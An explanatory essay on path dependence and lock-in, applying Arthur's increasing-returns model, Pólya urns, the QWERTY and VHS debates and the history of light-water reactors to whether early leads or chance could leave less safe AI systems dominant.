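# Path dependence in AI development: how chance, early leads and business failures affect which AI systems prevail

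## What path dependence means and what it is said to explain in AI

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Economists developed the idea of path dependence in the 1980s, partly to explain why technical standards such as the QWERTY keyboard outlast the conditions that produced them, and political scientists later adopted it. The idea supports an argument that the AI systems most people end up using need not be the best or the safest, because an early lead can reinforce itself and luck partly determines who gets it.

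Imagine that two firms build equally good AI assistants, but one launches in March and the other in September. By September, the first firm has six months of income to spend on its next system, a record of how people use its product, and customers whose own software relies on it. The second firm has none of these. The lead might not matter if customers switch as soon as someone undercuts the price. Or it might affect whose shareholders get rich, while the public ends up with much the same kind of assistant either way. But if the assistants differ in something buyers rarely examine, such as how firmly each refuses to help with a dangerous request, the six-month lead could determine which set of safeguards most people live with.

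### The weak sense and the strong sense

In its weak sense, path dependence means that history matters. The economic historian Puffert writes in *path dependence* that present conditions alone do not explain an economic outcome, because it also depends on earlier outcomes. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, finds this broad usage too loose to be very useful, though he gives a sensible example of it. An organisation with 40 percent of its potential members is in a very different position if it once had 100 percent than if it once had 10 percent. The weak sense does not imply that a path is hard to leave. An early event can even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction, as an AI accident might if it led to strict regulation.

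Path dependence in the strong sense requires several stable outcomes, with early events selecting among them. A marble dropped into an egg carton settles in a hollow that depends on where it fell, whereas a marble dropped anywhere into a bowl ends up at the bottom. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, formally defines a random process as path dependent if the probability distribution it approaches in the long run depends on the process's own history.

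Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes the two senses formally. Let $x_t$ be the outcome in period $t$ and $h_t$ the history up to then, so that $x_{t+1} = G_t(h_t)$, where $G_t$ may give probabilities rather than a certain result. Page calls a process outcome-dependent if the outcome in a period depends on past outcomes or on the date, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the other way round. His example is the westward expansion of the United States. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold seekers went first affected which regions filled up first, but people might eventually have moved from Ohio to California anyway. Similarly, the launch dates of AI systems might decide which firm has the most users in a given year without affecting the kind of system everyone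 uses a decade later.

Pierson uses an urn to show why early events matter more than late ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each turn, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. With $r$ red and $b$ black balls in the urn, the chance of drawing red is $r/(r+b)$. Drawing red on the first turn raises the red share from one half to two thirds, but drawing red when the urn holds fifty of each raises it only from 50 percent to about 50.5. The share therefore settles at an unpredictable level, and a hundred repetitions would probably settle at a hundred different levels. Page thinks the urn is a poor standard example because the odds depend only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, not on their order, which is what historians usually care about. The urn also lacks a winner, since neither colour has to drive out the other.

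### Small events and lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first the traffic is mixed, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone adopts it. A dog running into the road or the timing of some traffic lights may put that side ahead. Arthur calls these "historical small events", meaning events or conditions too fine-grained for an observer's model to capture. Someone with complete knowledge could have predicted which side would prevail.

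A late shipment of chips or a founder's quarrel with an investor has ordinary causes. Under this definition, calling such an event chance means only that no reasonable forecast of the winner would have included it and that it has little to do with whose system is better.

The island also illustrates lock-in, the state in which newcomers choose the leading option whatever they would otherwise prefer. A driver who likes the left will keep right if everyone else does. David describes lock-in as entry into a trapping region, which a system leaves only when an outside shock changes the conditions. American telephony received such a shock in the 1950s, when microwave transmission arrived and undermined the existing regulatory order, a process that ended with the break-up of AT&T.

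David cautions that Arthur's later phrase "lock-in by small historical events" could be misread to mean that the small event creates the stability. Keeping right is stable because drivers want to avoid each other, and the dog only determines which side they choose. Similarly, a lucky launch date may produce a lead, but something else has to make that lead self-sustaining.

### What exactly might dominate

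People who worry about which AI will "win" can mean different things. Some may mean which company will dominate, in the ordinary sense of having most of the customers. The candidates include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. This takes enormous computing power and a great deal of money.

Another is a particular model. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it by having it make these predictions on a vast body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the predictions improve. A single set of weights may serve millions of people and be replaced within a year.

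An architecture is the plan of a model's computations, and many models can share the same one. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. For each piece of text, a transformer calculates how relevant the other pieces are to it (in most language models, only the earlier pieces) and combines their information accordingly. A rival firm can train the same architecture on its own data and get its own weights.

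Training methods can also spread or die out. One example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on that second model. Developers use this method to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse some of them. Safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, can spread or die out too.

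In this report, "design" means anything that can be copied from one AI system to the next: architecture, training method, trained behaviour and safeguards. A design can outlast the firm that used it, as the history of railways shows. The engineer George Stephenson took a gauge, or track width, of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The Grand Junction Railway absorbed that company in 1845, but the gauge spread to more than half of the world's railway routes, according to Puffert, although most engineers have favoured a broader one and none of the original equipment is still in service. The gauge has lasted because track and rolling stock wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains.

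An AI firm could disappear after its competitors had copied its training method, and the method would survive. A firm could also prosper but quietly drop a safeguard that no other firm had adopted. Counting the surviving firms is therefore a poor way to find out which safety practices have survived. Whether a model outlasts its developer depends largely on how it was released. Anyone with the hardware can keep running a model whose weights were published, but a model that customers could only reach over the internet may disappear with the firm.

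### The argument in five premises

The argument that path dependence could leave the world with less safe AI than it might have had runs as follows.

1. Designs differ in safety. If all systems carried the same risks, it would make no difference to safety which of them prevailed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that choices about training data and later training can produce measurable differences in behaviour between models, and that successor systems may inherit them. He calls these lasting traces "foundational imprints". His examples are the refusals of some Chinese models on politically sensitive subjects and the description of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as "anti-woke". The refusals are at least a difference in behaviour, though a political one, while the Grok example concerns a public stance more than a measurement. Neither shows that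 one design is safer than another.

2. Adoption feeds back on itself. Economists speak of increasing returns to adoption when an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In AI the feedback might run through income, data from use, or the software that customers build around a product. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes a setting where this is plausible. AI agents now write and test code, the logs of their work become material for further learning, and written specifications become standing guidance for the agents. She expects new path dependencies as a result, but she does not measure how hard it is to change supplier. Adoption can also push the other way. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets dearer as the good dam sites run out, and a shortage of chips or electricity could do the same to a popular AI system.

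3. The early order is partly chance. The word "partly" is necessary, because firms plan their launches and some plan better than others. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a short profile of the economist, allows for both when it describes a company getting ahead "by chance or clever strategy", with Facebook's contest against Myspace as an example. Puffert (2024), in *Path Dependence*, likewise treats forward-looking choice and the legacy of past events as working together. The premise needs only enough luck that a slightly different year could have produced a different leader.

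4. Exits are hard to reverse. An exit is the end of a firm as an independent developer, whether through bankruptcy, closure, sale or the hiring away of its staff. Once the researchers have scattered and the computing contracts have lapsed, putting the firm back together is likely to cost far more than keeping it going would have. Pierson borrows an image from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares path dependence to climbing a tree: the climber can clamber across to another branch, and must if her own dies, but mostly she follows the one she started on. Levi had countries and regions in mind, so the image lends the claim about AI firms some plausibility and no evidence.

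5. Selection for safety is too weak to correct the result. Selection is the spread of some designs at the expense of others because of their traits. If buyers, courts and regulators punished unsafe systems severely enough, a safer design could overtake its competitors from a late start. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose objections Puffert sets out, argue that profit-seeking people will generally put an inferior outcome right unless doing so costs more than it is worth. In the case of safety this requires somebody to earn money from the repair. When the harm would fall mostly on outsiders, neither the seller nor the buyer has much reason to pay for preventing it.

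If all five are true, the AI systems that come to dominate may be less safe than others that were within reach, even though no one chose that result. However, David insists that a locked-in outcome can be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets.

The conclusion depends more on feedback from adoption than on chance. Without that feedback, a better system that arrives late can still win customers over. Removing chance would make the outcome predictable, but not necessarily safer. If the early lead always went to the firm that skipped the most testing, the result would be worse than if the leader were chosen at random. Feedback alone also doesn't explain why a design would persist, because income and customers go to a firm, and a firm with a secure market can still replace its training method every year. An early lead fixes a design only if later systems inherit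 it, either from the leader's own earlier models or through imitation by competitors.

### The rival claim

The opposing view is that the outcome would be much the same whichever developer led. One argument for this is competition. Every developer faces the same customers and costs, so those who stray from what works have to return to it or go out of business. Another argument is technical necessity, meaning that there are only a few ways to build a capable system and everyone eventually finds them. Both arguments predict convergence, the tendency of separate lines of development to arrive at similar designs.

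Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy, states the determinist view bluntly in a blog post quoted in Drago's *Technocalvinism*. The company considers whether to build agents that automate entire jobs or more modest tools, and Drago reads its answer as advice to join a trend that nobody can stop. He rejects this and thinks people can still favour some technologies over others. Jedlička objects to technological determinism more generally because he thinks it underrates institutions and organised opposition, but he grants that it draws attention to hard limits, such as energy, that will constrain any AI system whoever builds it.

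People can accept convergence without welcoming where it leads. *water above the ocean*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes a determinist position of its own and presents it as a reason for alarm, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour might not treat them well.

AI development can also converge in some respects but not others. Physical and economic limits might make widespread automation very likely without determining what each model will refuse to do. If the two firms that launched in March and September both train transformers on human feedback, the six months between them cannot affect the architecture, but could still determine which firm's instructions to human raters shape the most widely used assistant.

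## How an early lead can become permanent

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall concluded that if every firm's costs fall as it grows, whichever firm gets off to a good start will end up with the whole market, but his theory could not predict which firm that would be. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* describes how he got around this problem by treating the growth of a market as a series of chance events, each of which shifts the odds. Four leading journals rejected the idea over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the article has more than 13,000 citations and limited the belief that markets choose the best technology to certain conditions.

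### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each buyer waits until their old machine wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it permanently. Half the buyers, the R-buyers, would prefer A if nobody had yet adopted either. The other half, the S-buyers, would prefer B. Both types also benefit from past adoption of the technology they choose, because a technology improves as people gain experience with it.

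| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| S-buyer | $a_S + s n_A$ | $b_S + s n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and $r$ and $s$ measure how much each past adopter adds to a technology's value for a new buyer of each type. The preferences mean that $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$.

An S-buyer gives up B for A when $a_S + s n_A > b_S + s n_B$, which rearranges to

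$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

In the same way, an R-buyer gives up A for B when

$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}.$$

Each threshold equals a preference gap divided by the strength of the feedback. Once the lead passes a threshold, both types of buyer choose the leader, so every purchase increases the lead.

Between the thresholds, R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one depending on who arrives next. To someone who cannot foresee the order of arrival, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. This is called a random walk, and the thresholds are called absorbing barriers because the walk ends when it reaches one. With unlimited buyers, the lead is certain to reach a threshold eventually.

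### A worked example

Suppose two technologies compete, and each past adopter of one adds 0.1 to its value for every later buyer. Suppose also that a buyer who finds the two equally good chooses the one with more adopters.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Preference gap | Lead at which this buyer switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | $10 + 0.1 n_A$ | $8 + 0.1 n_B$ | 2, for A | B ahead by 20 |
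| S-buyer | $6 + 0.1 n_A$ | $10 + 0.1 n_B$ | 4, for B | A ahead by 40 |

B is better on average. With equal adoption, its basic value averages 9 across the two types, against 8 for A.

If 130 people have chosen A and 95 have chosen B, an S-buyer gets a benefit of 19 from A and 19.5 from B, and so still chooses B. But if five R-buyers choose A first, A has 135 adopters and the S-buyer gets 19.5 from either. Ties go to A, so the S-buyer and everyone who follows choose A.

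B's chance of winning follows from the fact that a fair coin-tossing game has expected winnings of zero. Let $p$ be the probability that A wins. The walk ends with A ahead by 40 with probability $p$ and behind by 20 with probability $1-p$, so

$$40p - 20(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. B therefore wins with probability 2/3. It does better because S-buyers are harder to convert, not because there are more of them.

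If A starts $x$ adopters ahead, the same reasoning gives it a probability of $(x+20)/60$. A head start of ten raises A's chance to 1/2 and lowers B's to 1/2. The contest then lasts another 900 purchases on average, yet ten early sales have cancelled the whole of B's advantage. (Arthur's working paper and an online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, both print the formula for equal numbers of buyers with A's and B's chances swapped.)

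Stronger feedback makes a head start more valuable without changing the odds from a level start. With feedback of 0.05 per adopter, the lead needed to lock in doubles to 80 for A and 40 for B. From a level start, B's chance of winning is still 2/3, though lock-in takes 3,200 purchases on average instead of 800. A ten-buyer head start for A reduces B's chance only to 7/12. With feedback of 0.4 per adopter, A needs a lead of just ten, so the same head start locks in A before B has made a sale.

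B's good odds also depend on buyers valuing its advantages, because in this model a safety benefit that buyers ignore does not improve a design's odds. Suppose two of the four points by which S-buyers prefer B come from protecting outsiders, which S-buyers ignore. They then value B at 8, both thresholds become 20, and B's chance falls to 1/2, although its total benefits have not changed.

### Four properties of the outcome

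Arthur identifies four properties of competition under increasing returns.

The outcome may be inefficient. If A wins, as it does one time in three, R-buyers are 2 points better off than if B had won and S-buyers are 4 points worse off, an average loss of 1. Inefficiency can also occur without chance. Puffert reproduces a table of Arthur's in which all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses A too. B would have matched A at thirty adopters and been worth 31 to A's 19 at ninety, but nobody ever chooses it. The result is the same whatever order the buyers arrive in, which confirms Page's point that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence.

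The outcome is also inflexible, meaning that small changes to the payoffs no longer affect it. In the worked example, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 on B at the outset would win over the R-buyers and give B the market. Once A leads by 1,000, winning back an S-buyer would take a subsidy of more than 96, and attracting an R-buyer would take more than 102. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the start. He admits that it may be hard to tell then which technology will turn out better, and that exploring many unknown paths is expensive. A policy of keeping two technologies in balance is on what he calls a razor edge, because a small subsidy fails to revive the loser and a large one drives out the winner.

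The third property is unpredictability. Arthur imagines an observer who knows every preference and payoff but not when each buyer's old machine will wear out. Those dates are the model's "small events." The observer can calculate that B has a two-thirds chance of winning, but cannot forecast its final market share.

Finally, the process is non-ergodic, which means that under increasing returns, small early events can change the long-run result instead of averaging out. Two markets with identical preferences can therefore end up with different technologies. In Arthur's model, both the economic structure and these small events seem to help cause the outcome, although he concludes from non-ergodicity that the cause must be one or the other. In the worked example, preferences and feedback set the odds at two to one, and the order of arrival determines which of the two possible results occurs.

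Arthur contrasts increasing returns with constant returns, where past adoption makes no difference, and diminishing returns, where it makes a technology less attractive.

| Returns to adoption | Always efficient? | Always flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

With constant returns, R-buyers always choose A and S-buyers always choose B. After 10,000 purchases, one technology typically leads by about 100, which puts A's share only half a percentage point from 50 percent, and that gap keeps shrinking. Small subsidies have no effect because no buyer is close to switching. With diminishing returns, a technology that gets too far ahead loses its own supporters. If each adopter in the example lowered a technology's value by 0.1, A could never get much more than 20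 ahead or 40 behind, so the market would again split evenly.

Real markets can stay divided for other reasons. In Arthur's example, two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

### Feedback without a winner

Feedback can also settle market shares without driving any competitor out. In the urn described earlier, named after the mathematician George Pólya, each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black, it holds 100 balls after 98 draws, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so 99 red balls are as likely as 50.

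The shares settle because the feedback is just strong enough to preserve a lead but not to increase it. If two-thirds of the balls are red, the next ball added has a two-thirds chance of being red, so red's expected share stays at two-thirds. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated the urn alongside Arthur's other models and found that the final shares became easy to predict after the first few steps.

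A more general urn makes the chance of adding a red ball any function $f(x)$ of red's current share $x$. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews this model, which three groups discovered independently, Arthur and two colleagues among them. Red tends to gain whenever $f(x) > x$ and to lose ground whenever $f(x) < x$. For instance, if

$$f(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2},$$

a colour with 60 percent of the balls gets about 69 percent of the new ones, and its share tends towards 100 percent. Other functions have stable points in between, so that a market might settle at 80 to 20. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, describe a wide class of such processes in which early random fluctuations determine which of several possible outcomes occurs.

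A rough test for any market leader is to compare its share of new users with its share of existing ones. An AI firm with 60 percent of both is like the red balls in Pólya's urn. Its early luck may last a very long time, but it isn't on course to take the whole market. To do that, it has to win a larger share of new users than it has of existing ones.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In Arthur's model, the millionth adopter adds as much to a technology's value as the first. He acknowledges that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can share the market. In the worked example, suppose each technology's total gain stops growing at 3, which it reaches with thirty adopters. S-buyers, who prefer B by 4, will never switch to A. R-buyers will switch to B only if A has won no more than ten buyers, so A keeps them once it has eleven. After that, neither technology can lock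 in. An AI developer's lead would be limited in the same way if it learned little from its second million users that it hadn't learned from its first.

The model also leaves out prices. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can pay buyers to try the one with better prospects. Puffert describes how Liebowitz and Margolis criticize Arthur's argument for this omission. In the table with identical buyers, an owner of B could sell below cost at first and charge more later. The subsidy would start at about 6 per sale, fall to zero after twenty sales, and total roughly 63. By the ninetieth sale, B would be worth 31 to a buyer, compared with 10 for the untried A, so the owner could easily recover the subsidy.

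That objection is strong when the owner of B knows the figures in the table. Puffert replies that people in the cases of interest usually cannot foresee future payoffs, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow had already identified limited information as the setting where Arthur's approach applies. A market might lock in before anyone learns that B improves three times as fast. The owner of B also needs enough cash to cover the early losses, and the owner of A can cut prices too. In the first example, a discount of 1 on A moves both thresholds to 30 and makes the odds even, the same benefit as a ten-buyer head start. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel likewise treat this kind of sponsorship as shifting the barriers without changing the mechanism.

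Arthur's buyers look only at past adoption, but people choosing a standard also care how many others will adopt it later. If they expect A to prevail, they buy A, and their expectation comes true even if they had very little evidence for it at first. According to the 1989 article, rational expectations about later buyers can therefore strengthen the tendency to lock in.

Lock-in may also take longer than a real market lasts. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters. Each of the two types of adopter valued its preferred technology at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and a technology's value rose by 0.01 with each adoption, so either technology locked in once it led by 60. All ten runs headed for lock-in, though not all had reached it by the end. When they halved the feedback to 0.005, lock-in often failed to occur. Halving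 the feedback doubles the required lead from 60 to 120. From a level start, the wait for lock-in is on average the square of that lead, so it rises from 3,600 purchases to 14,400, more than the whole market. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel had a similar result with a required lead of 30 and only 500 adopters, where three of their twenty runs locked in.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then assumed that buyers could not notice a lead smaller than 5 percent of the market and followed their own preferences when they noticed no lead. This change prevented nine runs out of ten from locking in. A lead of 60 buyers falls below 5 percent once the market passes 1,200 buyers, and from then on the lead needed to sway anyone grows in proportion to the market. A lead that follows a random walk tends to grow much more slowly, so a market that hasn't locked in early probably never will.

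In *The triple helix*, Leydesdorff (2000) found that lock-ins also seldom occur when buyers have mild brand loyalty and will pay up to 5 percent more for the product they prefer. This result depends on the premium being a percentage, so that it grows as sales increase a technology's value. After 5,000 sales of each technology, 5 percent of its value is about 2.5, and it takes a lead of more than 300 sales to convert an S-buyer. A fixed premium would move the barriers further apart only once, and the random walk would still eventually reach one of them. Arthur noted in 1983 that barriers which widen fast enough may prevent switching altogether.

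However, not every realistic change to Arthur's model weakens lock-in. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel object that feedback in the model changes no one's choice until it outweighs a buyer's full preference for one product over the other. They replaced Arthur's two types of buyer with buyers whose preferences follow a bell curve, most of them nearly indifferent. Feedback could then influence even the second buyer. When competing products are close substitutes, as they assume, a small early lead is likely to matter sooner than it does in Arthur's model.

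### Breaking a lock-in

In Arthur's model, technologies improve only through adoption, so it doesn't show whether a later breakthrough could let the losing technology recover. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar tested this by letting A take two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers, then multiplying B's basic appeal by ten for both types of buyer and cutting A's to a tenth. None of the lock-ins broke. S-buyers now preferred B by almost 8 points, but each adopter adds 0.01 to a technology's appeal, so a lead of 800 adopters cancels that preference, and a locked-in leader extends its lead with every sale. Dislodging A took a further tenfold change, after which B usually locked in instead.

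The result was very different when the strength of the feedback depended on the technology rather than the buyer. Halving the feedback for A after it had won two-thirds of the market immediately reversed the lock-in. A had twice as many adopters as B, but each now added half as much, so the two technologies were level again and A's share began to fall. A late entrant to AI with a better product would resemble the breakthrough that failed, but one that learned twice as much from each customer as the leader did might catch up from a long way behind.

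Another way out is to remove the feedback. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar set it to zero for S-buyers, those buyers returned to B and the market tended back towards balance. Leydesdorff's example is the VHS video cassette, which would lose its advantage of having more compatible tapes once people could download films. He concludes that the loser should look for a change that makes the leader's network irrelevant, rather than improve its product for a contest it has already lost. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that such a change must come from outside the mutual reinforcement of market and technology, for example from political decisions. In their equations, this third influence can destabilise an established technology, but it can also entrench it further if it pushes in the same direction as the other two.

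## Can a worse or less safe design win?

Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win in theory. Whether one has ever won in practice depends partly on what "inferior" means. A design may be worse than its rival is today, or worse than the rival would have become with equal development. Increasing returns produce the second kind of inferiority much more readily, because the winner improves with use while the loser does not. In Arthur's table of identical buyers, each buyer is right to choose A, even though B would have become the better technology if the same people had chosen it.

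Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses the second meaning, in which the superior technology is the one whose survival would have brought the largest net benefit from the whole process of choosing. This definition is hard to apply because it requires comparing the actual industry with one that nobody built.

A less safe design need not be worse, in either sense, for the people who buy it. They may want exactly that design if it is cheap and its accidents mostly hurt other people.

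### The QWERTY keyboard

Keyboards make an unusually clean test of whether a worse design can win. As more people type on QWERTY, it becomes more convenient to know, but the layout itself doesn't improve. If another layout is faster, timed typing tests should show it.

David told the story of the QWERTY keyboard in 1985. Christopher Latham Sholes, who patented his typewriter in 1868, arranged the keys partly to stop them jamming. The machine that jammed soon went out of use, and other makers offered layouts meant for fast typing. As Puffert summarises David's account, QWERTY beat them largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. David named three conditions that keep such a pattern in place: the parts of the system have to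 fit each other, everyone gains from using the same system, and the investment, which for keyboards is most importantly the typist's training, is hard to undo.

David also thought the winning layout was bad. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival keyboard in 1936. A wartime US Navy experiment appeared to show that the cost of retraining typists on it could be recovered in about ten days.

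The economists Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this evidence in 1990 and again, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They found a copy of the Navy report at an organisation that promotes Dvorak's keyboard. In the Navy's study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. A second group of eighteen retrained on QWERTY, starting at 29 words a minute and gaining 28 percent.

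The two groups were not comparable. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity, so they would probably have improved a good deal on any keyboard, while the report gave no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The experimenters also measured the groups differently. They compared the first and last tests for Dvorak, but averaged the first four and the last four for QWERTY, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Doubling that group's 28 percent gain would still leave it short of the Dvorak group's 75 percent, but the choice of typists could easily explain the rest of the gap. An expert on office machines reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

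Better studies found a much smaller difference. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic research that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted, estimated that QWERTY was about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. With differences of this size, retraining an experienced typist is not clearly worthwhile.

Liebowitz and Margolis's attack left David's explanation of how QWERTY won largely intact. They showed that typists on other keyboards had also won speed contests, which undermines the popular story that one contest in Cincinnati in 1888 decided the matter, but David's explanation relied on typing lessons. They replied that makers of rival machines could have offered lessons with each sale, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that the makers did. QWERTY therefore remains a plausible example of a slightly worse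 design surviving because of its history, though a poor example of a much worse one doing so.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, who had earlier criticized the keyboard example, divided path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They illustrated the degrees with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

| Degree | What happened | Video example |
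|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | The formats were equally good and one won arbitrarily |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known | Betamax later proved better in ways early buyers could not foresee |
| Third | Someone knew of a better option, it was feasible, and the market still missed it | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but none knew that the others did |

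Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. It requires someone to know enough to make the right choice but fail to profit from it, for instance by buying the rights to the better technology cheaply and promoting it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this unlikely and think the better format won the actual contest between Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape. RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead gave it little protection because buyers could see that VHS recorded for longer and cared about the difference.

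David replied that the third degree is close to incoherent, because a lock-in could hardly be stable if everyone knew they would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it. In his account, lock-in occurs when the costs of moving together are too high. Shalizi (1995), in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, explains how firms can stay locked in even when a change would benefit everyone. A firm that switches alone pays for new equipment and training, loses the advantages of using what others use, and falls behind competitors that didn't switch, so each firm is right to stay as long as the others do.

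David also objects to taking the cost of escape as given, because some of it might have been avoidable at the start. Before 2000, programmers spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. The repairs were worthwhile once the software existed, but a trivial change in the original programs might have made them unnecessary. Under the three degrees, an outcome can count as efficient today only because undoing it has become too expensive.

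A dangerous design might win because nobody could have known about the danger. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and say it involved no inefficiency in any meaningful sense, given what people knew. That is a fair judgement of the buyers, but the design is just as dangerous. David notes that Liebowitz and Margolis leave out the economist Oliver Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public authority. Getting buyers to adopt a safer design that saves them nothing would probably require public authority.

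### The reactor that won

Nuclear power is the closest precedent in which safety was at stake. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they keep splitting uranium atoms, and a coolant, which carries off the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, which lets them run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors have usually used graphite as the moderator.

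In the early 1950s no type of nuclear reactor was clearly best. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of American studies that put the cost of power at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 0.65 for a fast breeder, 0.68 for a pressurised-water reactor and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. Boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors are the two main kinds of light-water reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between the highest and lowest figures might lie within the margin of error.

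Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, chose a pressurised-water reactor for submarines before some studies of the alternatives were complete. A submarine needs a compact, dependable engine, and the cost of the electricity hardly matters. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that trouble with the sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine *Seawolf* made the choice easier. That reactor had some superior characteristics but was less reliable.

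After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials came to value a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power more than a careful search for the best way to produce it. Rickover had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he proposed a civilian power station as a fallback, because it would yield knowledge useful for a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research first but was overruled, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used a pressurised-water reactor.

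By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the main builders of light-water reactors, had finished or begun eight power reactors in America and Europe. In 1963 General Electric offered a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price and agreed to cover any unforeseen costs. It promised electricity for 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

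According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely than light-water ones to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, partly because operators could refuel them while running, which suited making plutonium for weapons. The members of Euratom, the joint European atomic energy body, had a gas-graphite design from France, but American subsidies went only to reactor types that had been tested in the United States. The Europeans' willingness to drop their own design encouraged American utilities to trust light water, and the rush of American orders in turn reassured the Europeans. Very little of this confidence came from experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

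### Was light water worse?

In Cowan's comparison, light-water reactors have a high power density, meaning that they produce a lot of heat in a small space. This is convenient in a submarine, but it leaves operators less time to respond if the coolant escapes. A pressurised-water reactor also keeps its core in one large steel pressure vessel, whose failure could be catastrophic, whereas the Canadian heavy-water reactor, the CANDU, divides the pressure among many small tubes. Light-water reactors had also, on average, had a lower load factor than heavy-water reactors, meaning that they produced a smaller share of what they would have at constant full power. Cowan gives two estimates of the cost of CANDU power, a higher one based on the world average load factor and a lower one that assumes the plants run as well as they did under the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro. Some of these figures came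 from Ontario Hydro, which had an interest in the result.

Cowan reports that light water reactors have a reputation for being inferior to other technologies, but he adds in a note that the load factors don't account for differences in regulation. If each country is given equal weight, light water does much better, largely because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, though it still trails heavy water. A plant's good performance may depend more on its operators than on its design.

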